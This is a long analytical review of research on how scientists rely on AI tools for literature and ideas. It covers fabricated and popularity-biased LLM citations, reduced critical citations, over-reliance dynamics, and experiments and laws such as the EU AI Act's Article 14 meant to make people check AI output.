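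These signs resemble the evidence that Goldman recommends to novices, such as credentials and the opinions of other experts. They work best for people who already know who a field's main authors are. They are also weaker evidence when an LLM supplied the reference, because fabricated references often carry real names. Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in fabricated references were only 22% less likely than those in real references to match an existing researcher. The ones who did match tended to have published a lot, so a famous name does little to show that a paper exists.

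A familiar name also cannot help with missing papers. One participant complained that he could not tell how the tool chose papers to add after a search. Another described references that probably existed but had no real connection to the subject.

Eight participants rechecked authors' names, years and citations by hand, often more than once, and ten used AI only for tasks where a mistake would matter little. Checking uses up some of the time the tools save. Researchers interviewed for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) said they now spent less effort finding papers and more verifying them. One had stopped using AI to find literature because so many of the sources did not exist.

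*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a survey of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI review tool. When asked how far they trusted its summaries and reports without further checking, 22 answered 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Participants who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust it more. The share answering 4 or 5 was 30% among researchers and 43.5% among other participants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey measured stated trust, so some of the 22 might still check a review before relying on it.

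Many of the doctoral students in the study by Gautam and colleagues began their degrees before AI tools were widely available and learned to do research without them. They could compare a tool's suggestions with authors and journals they already knew. A student who has learned her field mainly from AI reviews will recognise fewer names, and she may have learned some of those from the same tools.

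## How shared tools affect what a field reads and studies

When most new students in a field use the same tool to find papers, an important paper that the tool leaves out may lose most of its future readers, including the few who would have built on it. A bias too small for any one reader to notice can then affect what the whole field knows. If only one student relied on the tool, the harm would fall mostly on her.

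### One tool with many users

Suppose 1,000 students enter a field and get their reading lists from 50 supervisors, each of whom independently leaves out any given important paper 20% of the time. Each important paper will be on about 800 students' lists. Now suppose all 1,000 students instead use one tool, which also leaves out 20% of the important papers but gives everyone the same list. The average student is no worse off, because her list still has 80% of the important papers, but the other 20% are no longer on anyone's list.

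Real cases are less extreme. Supervisors copy from each other, and AI tools often give different lists to people who ask the same question. This variation helps less if all the lists favour the same kinds of papers. For example, they may share a *popularity bias*, which means recommending well-known papers more often than their relevance warrants.

Popularity bias can reinforce itself if a tool uses citations to decide what to recommend and researchers then cite what it recommends. Take two equally good papers, one with 60 citations and one with 40, and a tool that recommends papers in proportion to the square of their citations. The squares are 3,600 and 1,600, so the first paper gets 3,600/5,200, or about 69%, of the next 100 citations. If the tool updates its figures after every 100 citations, the gap keeps growing:

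| Citations added since the start | First paper's share of the latest 100 | First paper's share of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60% |
| 100 | 69% | 65% |
| 200 | 77% | 69% |
| 300 | 83% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 86% |

Suppose one paper has 60 citations, another has 40, and a tool recommends them in proportion to their citations. The first paper gets 60 of the next 100 citations on average, so its average share stays at 60%. If the tool updates after every citation, the first paper would nearly always end up with between 50% and 70% of the total. If the two papers had started with three citations and two, the average would still be 60%, but the first paper could easily end up with anything from 20% to 90%. A few early readers can therefore matter a great deal, which fits the finding that a single day at the top of arXiv's list seems to have affected citations for years.

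The example assumes that every citation comes through the tool. If only 30% did, and the rest were divided in proportion to the papers' existing shares, the first paper would get about 63 of the next 100 citations and its share would rise from 60% to just over 61%. The size of the effect depends on how strongly the tool favours popular papers and on how many people rely on it, but most of the evidence concerns only the first of these.

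### References suggested from memory

Long before LLMs, sociologists named this pattern the *Matthew effect*, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, tested whether LLMs strengthen it. They took 166 machine-learning papers that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, hid the references in the introductions, and asked GPT-4 to suggest a work for each hidden reference from memory.

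About 64% of the suggestions matched a real paper. These papers had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the references the human authors had chosen. The bias remained after the researchers controlled for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue. Repeated runs of the same request shared only 17% of their references on average, so users would often have received different lists, but all of them would have favoured highly cited work.

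Members of the same group repeated the test on a larger scale in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025). They asked GPT-4o for references for 10,000 papers from many fields. About 90% of the real works it suggested were among the 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references.

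GPT-4o's suggestions that matched real works had more citations even than an equal number of the most cited references from each paper. The researchers made this comparison because fewer than half of the suggestions matched a real work, and a model that can cite only a few real papers on a subject will naturally cite the famous ones, which could have made the original comparison unfair.

Checking whether references exist doesn't correct this bias. In the machine-learning study, GPT-4 was most likely to invent a reference where the human authors had cited a less well-known paper. A careful researcher will delete the invented reference, and unless she then searches for a replacement, the less well-known paper goes uncited. (The invented references don't spread credit more widely either, since they tend to carry the names of prominent authors.)

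Both experiments tested models without a search tool. A tool that searches might recommend famous work less often than a model relying on memory, or more often if its database sorts papers by citations.

Whether models appear to favor highly cited papers also depends on what their recommendations are compared with. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three models for 50 important papers in each of four areas of AI. According to the abstract, the models tend to recommend highly cited papers, but according to the results section, their recommendations had fewer citations on average than a list of truly important papers. The researchers had built that list partly by sorting papers by citations, so almost any other list would have had a lower average.

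A student who asks for the most important papers in a field should expect famous ones, and she needs to know them. The bias harms her when a famous paper takes the place of a more relevant one. Tian and colleagues also found that the machine-learning papers on their own list were more disruptive on average than the models' recommendations. By the usual measure, a paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the work it built on. The paper that overturned half of the others might well be disruptive in this sense.

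### Refilling 64,000 citations

People cite papers for different reasons, and a bias may matter more for some reasons than for others. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing and removed the sentences that contained citations, one at a time. They gave six models the sentences before and after each gap, the paper's title and the section heading, and asked them to write a new sentence that cited the same number of real works. All the papers came out after the models' training ended.

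Another model then sorted the original and new sentences by the kind of citation they made. Supporting citations agree with the paper's own claims or approach, contrasting ones disagree with the cited work or claim to improve on it, and mentioning ones only give background. For the same kind of citation, the works the models chose were cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as often as the works people chose. This range evidently doesn't cover contrasting citations, where the gap was much smaller and two of the models chose less-cited works than people did.

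The models erred differently in their contrasting citations, choosing works 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people chose. People tend to disagree with recent papers that are not yet famous. The works people cited in contrast had about 322 citations on average, compared with 583 for the works they cited in support. A newcomer who relied on the models would therefore see less of the field's current arguments.

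The models also disagreed less often. About 19% of the human sentences were contrasting, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% of the models'. In one case, the human author had written that LLMs fail at a practical form of "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a different paper and a sentence saying that LLMs can show such abilities.

The models did not have the original sentences, so they were bound to miss some of the criticism, but their mistakes mostly turned criticism into support. Depending on the model, between 12.5% and 31.1% of contrasting sentences became supporting ones, while only 3.6% to 7.6% of supporting sentences became contrasting. Giving GPT-5.1 web search made essentially no difference to its tone.

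The labelling model might simply have rated LLM prose as friendlier, so three people labelled a small sample by hand. By majority vote, the share of contrasting sentences fell from 26% in the originals to 18% in GPT-5.1's versions, or from about 20 sentences to 14. This is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the much larger automated comparison.

The study covers only one field, and all six models are older than the current leading ones. It also looks only at unedited model output. A researcher who knows which papers she disagrees with would presumably put the criticism back, but a student who doesn't know would leave it out, and later readers of her paper would have one fewer sign that the question is in dispute.

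### Citing beyond one's own circle

LLMs seem to avoid one bias in human citations, the tendency of researchers to cite themselves and their collaborators. Liu and colleagues mapped co-authorship among more than two million researchers. People cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, depending on the kind of citation, compared with 0.5% to 1.6% for the models' replacement citations. Citing and cited authors were an average of 3.40 co-authorship links apart in people's citations and 3.65 to 3.89 in the models'.

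If shared tools lead people to cite their friends less, researchers outside well-connected groups could gain readers. Some self-citation is reasonable, because researchers build on their own work, but a paper is no more relevant because its author is a friend. The tools could also help newcomers, who don't yet have colleagues to tell them about good papers and would otherwise depend on their supervisor's circle.

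The experiment may overstate the benefit. Liu and colleagues didn't give the models the names of each paper's authors, so the models could hardly have favoured the authors' friends. However, GPT-4o was given the names in the test on 10,000 papers, and it still suggested fewer of the authors' own works than they had cited. The distances also cover only about a quarter of the human citations and at most a quarter of each model's, because many of the authors had no traceable connection.

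Models that recommend citations may lead researchers to cite a stranger's well-known paper instead of a colleague's little-known one. This would reduce favouritism towards friends but concentrate citations further on well-known papers.

The evidence on other kinds of favouritism is mixed. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested four models by giving them lists of real references with invented male or female author names and asking them to pick the ten most relevant. The same references appeared under both male and female names, so only the names could explain a difference in how often a model picked them. No model showed a detectable preference when a list had equal numbers of male and female authors. When the numbers were unequal, GPT-4o favoured male names, while the other three models showed no consistent preference. Three of the four models also tended to favour male names in lists of 30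 or more where men were the majority. Tian and colleagues found no evidence that models asked to recommend important scholars disproportionately named men, white people or people from developed countries.

### What researchers who use LLMs cite

A researcher can reject a model's suggestions, ask for less famous papers or use the model to find search terms. Studies of published papers show the combined effect of these choices, and their results are more hopeful than those of the experiments.

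*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that LLM-assisted papers cited more references than other recent papers, on a wider range of topics. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), which drew on 2.1 million preprints, Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who had adopted LLMs also cited more diverse work, including more books and more documents that were newer and less cited. The team counted only citations it could confirm as real, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' article *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026).

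These results may not contradict the experiments, because the two measure different things. The experiments gave people and models the same gap to fill, while the studies of published papers compared researchers who differed in more than their use of LLMs. People who adopt new tools early may already read more widely. LLM search tools may also find obscure papers that a model without search would never name. Still, the studies of published papers make it hard to claim that using an LLM generally pushes researchers towards famous papers.

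*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* warns that a larger pool of candidate references may bring in citations with little connection to the argument, as well as useful work from neighbouring fields. It adds that people also pad their reference lists without help from LLMs.

A field's reading can also become more uniform while each researcher's becomes more varied. Suppose two researchers each cite ten papers from their own specialities, with none in common. Both then ask the same tool for relevant work from other fields, and it gives them the same five papers. Each reference list now covers more topics, but a third of the papers on each list also appear on the other. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to measure how much different authors' lists overlap, as well as how varied each list is.

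### The range of topics in AI research

The most widely reported evidence that AI narrows science is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature*. James Evans, a co-author, had linked online access to narrower citation in 2008. The team used a language model to search 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for signs of AI methods and found them in 310,957.

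Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. Part of this difference may come from how the study defined users. If a scientist counts as a user after one paper that involves AI, prolific scientists have more chances to become users. Overall, 0.75% of papers involved AI. At that rate, someone who had written 50 papers would have a 31% chance of having at least one that involved AI by luck alone, compared with 4% for someone who had written five. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish that AI caused it.

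One study measured the range of topics by having a program assign each paper a point in an abstract space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The study then measured roughly how wide an area each of several batches of papers covered. The median was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers. Papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics in all six sciences studied and in more than 70% of their subfields.

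The 4.63% figure compares the range of topics in AI papers with the range in other papers. The abstract says that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics by this amount, and the University of Chicago, where Evans works, repeats the claim in its account of the study. This makes it sound as though science as a whole covers fewer topics than it used to. That would happen only if AI projects replaced more varied ones, not if scientists wrote the AI papers in addition to their usual work.

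The result is also weak evidence about recommendations, because the program looked for AI used as a research method. It would count a biologist who used a neural network to classify cells, even if she had found all her reading in a library, but not a chemist who asked a chatbot what to read and then ran an ordinary experiment. The most common methods in the study include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which sort or analyse data and don't recommend papers. LLMs appear only in the last few years of the data, and Hao and colleagues call their results for that period preliminary.

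A simpler explanation for the narrowing is that AI methods need data. Scientists can use them much more easily on topics with plenty of data, so AI papers cluster around those topics. How much scientists used AI on a topic was almost unrelated to its funding or original popularity. Better reading lists would not solve this clustering, and it could still harm science because questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for instance, often have little data.

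None of these studies shows that AI reading lists change which questions researchers choose to study, and there seems to be no published experiment that does. The nearest evidence comes from the NBER's weekly email, where the order of a list affected which papers economists read and cited. Choosing a research question is a bigger decision, and supervisors, funding and equipment also influence it. A convincing test might randomly assign different tools to university departments and compare their students' thesis topics several years later. Assigning tools to whole departments would matter because the feedback works through what colleagues read and cite.

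### Illusions of understanding

In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), the anthropologist Messeri and the psychologist Crockett argue that a field might not notice if its view had narrowed. They reviewed proposals for using AI throughout research, such as to summarise literature, stand in for human participants, analyse data and judge papers. They warn that scientists could produce more while understanding less, and describe three illusions that could hide this from them.

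In an *illusion of explanatory depth*, scientists believe they understand something better than they do. People often confuse what they know with what they can easily get from others, and an AI tool that always has an explanation ready could worsen this confusion. In an *illusion of exploratory breadth*, scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those they can test with AI tools. In an *illusion of objectivity*, they believe that a tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its developers' choices and its training data.

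These illusions would matter more if a whole field shared them. If some scientists use AI and others use older methods, one group may notice what the other has missed. Messeri and Crockett call the loss of this variety a *scientific monoculture*, by analogy with farming, where a single crop is efficient to grow but one disease can destroy all of it.

Scientists have arguably always relied on a shared understanding that no one of them has in full, and this works as long as someone in the community understands each part. Hardwig's 99 physicists had to take some of each other's numbers on trust, yet their paper added to what physicists knew. A physicist who doubted a number could ask the person responsible for it. If an AI system selected and summarised the literature for everyone, there might be nobody who could answer such a question.

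It is also unclear how common the illusions are. Messeri and Crockett base their argument largely on research about how people think in general, so they are predicting what scientists may do, not measuring it. The evidence from other AI users is mixed. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who used an AI assistant became more confident even when it misled them, which fits the argument. But Melumad and Yun's participants reported shallower knowledge after using an LLM than after searching the web, which suggests they were at least partly aware of what they had missed.

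Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster around topics with plenty of data. This fits the illusion of exploratory breadth, but it fits equally well if the scientists knew what they were leaving out and chose the easier topics anyway. Showing an illusion would require asking AI users how much of their field they think they have covered and comparing their answers with what they actually covered.

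AI tools could also widen the range of questions a field studies, for example if researchers asked them to look for neglected ones. It is less certain that researchers would use them this way, since careers often depend on publishing quickly on topics that reviewers already find interesting.

### Research ideas suggested by AI

An LLM can also suggest a research question directly, which is especially hard to check. People can look up a reference in seconds, but they can fully test a research idea only by doing the research, and until then they have to judge it by how it sounds.

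Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) studied these judgments in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*. Forty-nine specialists in language processing wrote research proposals, and an LLM system wrote others on the same topics. Reviewers who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals more novel, giving them an average of 5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.8 for the human ones. They rated the AI proposals slightly less feasible, but that difference could be due to chance.

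In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers tested whether these ratings held up once the ideas were carried out. They recruited 43 specialists and randomly assigned them proposals written by either people or the LLM. Each specialist spent over 100 hours carrying out the project and wrote a short paper about the results. Other specialists reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas no longer scored higher than the human ideas, and on many measures they scored lower.

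The reviewers in the first study were experts, so they could judge a proposal better than the student could. If their ratings poorly predicted which ideas would work, hers would probably be worse. A proposal's apparent novelty seems to be another misleading cue, like length or confident wording.

The second study included only 43 completed projects, all in one field, and a few months of work on a short paper can't show whether an idea would have led to useful results in five years. The study also used an LLM from 2024, and newer models may produce better ideas. But those ideas would still be hard to judge in advance.

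The system in the first study generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. If 100 doctoral students asked the same tool for a thesis topic in the same area, many might receive much the same suggestion. Some duplication is useful, because science needs people to repeat each other's work, but students who don't know they are duplicating each other cannot plan for it.

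The specialists in the second study had to work on the idea they were given, so the experiment shows what happens when people pursue AI ideas but not how often researchers would choose to pursue them.

### When colleagues stop checking

Unchecked use may also spread from person to person. A researcher who sees her colleagues paste in AI-suggested references without opening them may conclude that checking is unnecessary, and others may then conclude the same from watching her. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) explores this with a computer simulation of 400 people who face a series of tasks.

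For each task, a simulated person can work alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it. She chooses according to the expected quality of the result minus the effort. Checking takes effort, but it is the only way to learn for certain whether the answer was right. Accepting an answer unchecked gives her a weaker and overly favourable impression of its quality.

In one version, people also learned from their colleagues' experiences with the AI. Their opinions of it became more alike, but average over-reliance stayed about the same. In another version, accepting answers unchecked became more attractive when colleagues did it. As Biswas strengthened this social influence, the share of people who checked fell from 29% to 0.2% and the measure of over-reliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52, even though the AI had not become any worse.

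This result follows fairly directly from the assumption that unchecked use becomes more attractive when others do it. The simulation contains no data from real people that could show whether this happens. It is useful for distinguishing between talking to colleagues about how well a tool works, which need not increase over-reliance, and seeing them skip the checks, which might.

Biswas then tested three remedies at a medium level of social pull, where only 4% of people checked:

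| Change | Share of people who check |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Checking takes less effort | 12% |
| The social pull towards unchecked use is weaker | 17% |
| People can see when colleagues check | 100% |

Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than reducing the effort of checking, but the first remedy was tested at a much greater strength. In the model, the odds of choosing one option over another rise steeply with its advantage. If all of a person's colleagues accept answers unchecked, the social pull multiplies that person's odds of doing the same, rather than checking, by about 20. In the test of visible checking, Biswas made the pull from colleagues who check over three times as strong, which multiplies the odds of checking by about 22,000 if everyone else checks. The reduction in effort only roughly triples those odds. The ranking may therefore depend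 more on the strengths Biswas chose than on the kinds of remedy.

In real research groups, people can often see that a colleague uses a chatbot but not whether she opens the sources afterwards, because she does that alone and the finished paper doesn't show it. They may therefore overestimate how common unchecked use is. If social pull works as it does in the simulation, that mistaken belief alone could make some of them stop checking.

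## Attempts to make people check

People often accept advice they could have checked, so researchers have tried to change how people use it by adding explanations, delaying the advice, warning about errors, and marking the cases where it is most likely to be wrong. Lawmakers and publishers have instead required people to check the advice.

A measure that only makes people more suspicious will lead them to reject right advice as well as wrong advice. If the system is right much more often than its user, even a small rise in rejected right advice can cancel the benefit of rejecting more wrong advice, as calculated earlier. To show whether a measure helps, a test therefore has to report how often people reject right advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

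### Explanations

The most common remedy is to explain the advice, in the hope that people will notice when its reasoning is bad. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often don't improve decisions or reduce automation bias.

In one of these studies, radiologists saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists focused on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. Other studies found problems with explanations that were too simple or too complicated. The studies differed widely in design, so the review is better evidence that explanations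 are unreliable than of their average effect. The results fit Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for psychological reasons why explanations fail. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI system. About half also saw how much each of several car features had influenced the system's estimate. The system was normally right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered some of its input data to produce clear mistakes.

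In a study by Matschak and colleagues, participants who saw explanations found the system more transparent. Those who found it more transparent were less likely to give up a right answer after wrong advice. But they also tended to consider the system more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people with these beliefs gave up right answers more often. An explanation can therefore help people notice mistakes but also give them less reason to look for them. The study found no comparable effects on how often people corrected a wrong answer after right advice.

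The researchers assigned explanations at random, so the experiment is good evidence that explanations made the system seem more transparent. The later steps are less certain because participants reported their trust and their views on responsibility only after they had finished. People who had often followed the advice may have rated the system more highly because they had followed it.

People may also ignore explanations. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical prediction tool that showed users a gallery of the most similar patients. The people who helped build the tool liked the gallery, but wider audiences neither used it nor saw its value. Team members also saw clinicians trust the tool's predictions unconditionally, including some the team knew were wrong. These are the researchers' own observations, not an experiment, but most laboratory studies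 would miss the problem because their participants are paid to pay attention to the explanation.

### Evidence next to the answer

Unlike an explanation from the system, evidence can let a person test the system's output. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims to assess, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system predicted whether each claim was true or false, with a level of certainty. Half of its predictions were wrong. Participants could use the prediction or say that the claim needed more research. On the same screen, they could also open two documents that the system had used.

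In one experiment, one group read why the system had reached its verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty.

| Explanation | Participants used a right prediction | Participants used a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the system's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

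The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.164). If the reasons given for the verdict had any effect, they seem to have made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often, by about the same amount.

Participants read the evidence much more than people usually do. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, 10% to 28% of people clicked links to outside sources. Putting the documents on the same screen probably helped, but participants also had up to five minutes per claim and little else to do. Some participants seem to have read explanations instead of some of the documents. Among people given no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who read reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who read reasons for the certainty.

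Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the AI's claims. They may well be right, since participants named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. But every group could open the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse people would have done without them.

The option to ask for more research also matters, because participants didn't have to decide whether the claim was true. If they behaved the same way with a system that is right 90% of the time, then out of 100 predictions they would set aside about 24 right ones and six wrong ones, and use about four wrong ones. Setting aside the 24 right ones would take extra time but need not lead to mistakes. A student can do something similar by marking a paper's conclusion as unconfirmed in her notes.

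Even participants who were given evidence relied on cues to judge it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so some participants guessed how reliable a document was from its format and language. Many took statistics as a sign of credibility, although they could not tell where the numbers came from.

### Asking for a judgement first

A person who sees advice before thinking about a question may start from the advice and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Designers can delay the advice, show it only on request, or ask the person to answer first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, called such methods *cognitive forcing* and tested three of them on decisions about nutrition.

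According to Romeo and Conti, people in the cognitive forcing groups accepted wrong advice significantly less often than people who saw simple explanations, and both groups did about equally well when the advice was right. However, participants trusted and liked the forcing designs less because they took more effort, so a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason to avoid them. The study reported the three forcing methods together, so it is hard to tell which of them worked.

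In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested delayed advice separately in three experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a real AI system that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people sometimes saw the advice with the photographs and sometimes had to press a key to see it. When they had to press the key, they did so in only 26.5% of trials. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. When the AI was right, people did slightly worse if they had to ask for the advice, because they made mistakes that it would have prevented. When they did ask, they tended to follow the advice, right or wrong, presumably because they were already unsure.

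In the second experiment, people always saw the AI's verdict but could ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. Those who asked were less likely to follow the verdict and did worse when the AI was right. They seem to have asked when they already doubted the verdict, and the score did not remove their doubt.

The third experiment required a first judgement. Its 86 participants answered alone, saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them, and could then change their answer. The table compares this with showing the verdict from the start, as shares of all decisions:

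| Outcome | Verdict shown from the start | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right and the person was wrong | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| The AI and the person were both wrong | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| All wrong decisions | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The table shows the opposite. With a first judgement, people made fewer mistakes when the AI was right and more when it was wrong.

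The disagreement comes from how the paper counts over-reliance. It reports that over-reliance fell from 2.1% to 0.9% of decisions, but the 0.9% covers only decisions in which people saw the wrong verdict and switched to it. In another 1.9% of decisions, a person's first answer matched the AI's mistake, so no verdict appeared. The 2.1% probably includes many decisions in which people would have made the same mistake alone. The traditional scoring method described at the start has this problem, and here it affects only the 2.1% figure. The results for wrong verdicts are also uncertain because each person saw only about three of them under each arrangement.

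Showing advice only after a disagreement does nothing when the person and the system make the same mistake, but it can still be useful when the system is very accurate. Participants' first answers were right about 88% of the time. After they saw the disagreements, their final answers were right 93.2% of the time, slightly more often than the AI's.

Other studies in Romeo and Conti's review also found that people were more likely to agree with an AI's wrong answer if they saw it before forming their own. But people who answer first may cling to their answer when the AI contradicts it, or trust the AI too much after it has agreed with them. The AI's answer influences people more when they rush their final decision, and giving them more time can reduce that influence.

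All of these methods depend on the person being able to form a useful judgement of her own. Almost anyone can compare two faces, but a student new to a field cannot write her own reading list before she sees the tool's. Writing down what she expects the list to cover might help her notice a missing topic, but it would not help her notice a missing paper on a topic she has never heard of.

### Warnings

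Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested similar warnings in three experiments. Participants sorted images of fictional tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI system gave advice on 60 images and was wrong on ten of them, all with the same 60/40 mixture of colours. Participants then sorted another 25 images without the AI's advice.

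In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, or that 80% were right, or neither. The second and third used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third, with 243 people, also had a group that never received AI advice. The table gives the error rates for the kind of image on which the AI was always wrong:

| Experiment | What participants read or received | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
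|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The general warning almost halved errors in the second experiment but made hardly any difference in the third while the AI was on. The two experiments used nearly the same procedure, so the effect of such a warning is either small or unreliable. In the third experiment, warned participants still made about eight times as many errors as people without the AI.

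Vicente and Matute recommend telling users how often an AI system is wrong instead of how often it is right. The averages are consistent with this advice, but the difference between the two wordings was far from statistically significant (p = 0.997 in the second half of the AI-assisted task). The clearest difference was between people who read "20% wrong" and people who read no figure.

They also conclude that in the third experiment, the warning kept people from repeating the AI's mistakes after the AI was turned off. They reason that unwarned participants made significantly more errors than the group that never had the AI, while warned participants did not. These results don't show that the warning worked, because one group can reach significance while the other falls just short. The direct comparison between warned and unwarned participants was not significant.

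The warnings did not seem to make people reject correct advice, since error rates on the other images were similar with and without a warning. But the task was so easy that people could usually get those images right by looking, without the advice. Someone who depends on a system could not do this if a warning made her reject its correct answers.

Participants already had a fairly good idea of how often the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, those who read no accuracy figure guessed that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, when 17% were. They still followed many of the wrong ones. A person deciding whether to accept an answer needs to know how likely that particular answer is to be wrong, and a general warning gives only the overall risk.

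Seeing mistakes early may affect people more than reading about them. In another study that Romeo and Conti review, people who first encountered an intelligent system's weaknesses relied on it less and made fewer errors, but they also underestimated what it could do.

### Signals for individual cases

A signal can direct attention to the answers that most need it. In the trial described earlier, physicians who had completed a course on AI still accepted many planted errors. Qazi and colleagues have since tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six written cases with or without the signal. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

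One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for each case. The rating was the average of assessments by three LLMs from different model families. Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group they were in. The group that saw the additional information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

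This is one of the more promising results for people who have little time to check. If all of the improvement came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. But the published summary gives only one score for all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the signals also made physicians doubt some correct recommendations. The treatment group received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

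The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would be in practice. Other LLMs can probably spot many mistakes that a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they are less likely to spot ChatGPT's own, because different models often make the same mistakes. The light could then be green when a physician most needs a warning.

The light's usefulness also depends on how common errors are. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights will mark real errors. If only 5% are wrong, 30% of red lights will. Physicians who see two false alarms for every real one may start to ignore the light. A green light would be more reassuring in the second case, though, since only about 1% of recommendations marked green would be wrong.

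People do pay attention to such signals. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants used the AI's prediction 62.6% of the time when its stated certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. The researchers had chosen the claims so that high certainty was as common for wrong predictions as for right ones, so the signal could not help participants decide which predictions to use. A developer should test whether a signal separates right from wrong answers before showing it to people who cannot check the answers themselves.

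### Duties to oversee

Laws often require a person to supervise an AI system whose mistakes could do serious harm. The main example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, including many of those used in hiring, lending and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

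A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. An ordinary tool for finding papers would probably not count as high-risk.

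These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law has moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The experiments give some reason to doubt that awareness will be enough. Vicente and Matute's participants knew roughly how often the AI was wrong and followed it anyway. Vicente and Matute also point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. The requirement for two separate verifications is stronger because it specifies an action people must take, but it works only if the second person doesn't copy the first.

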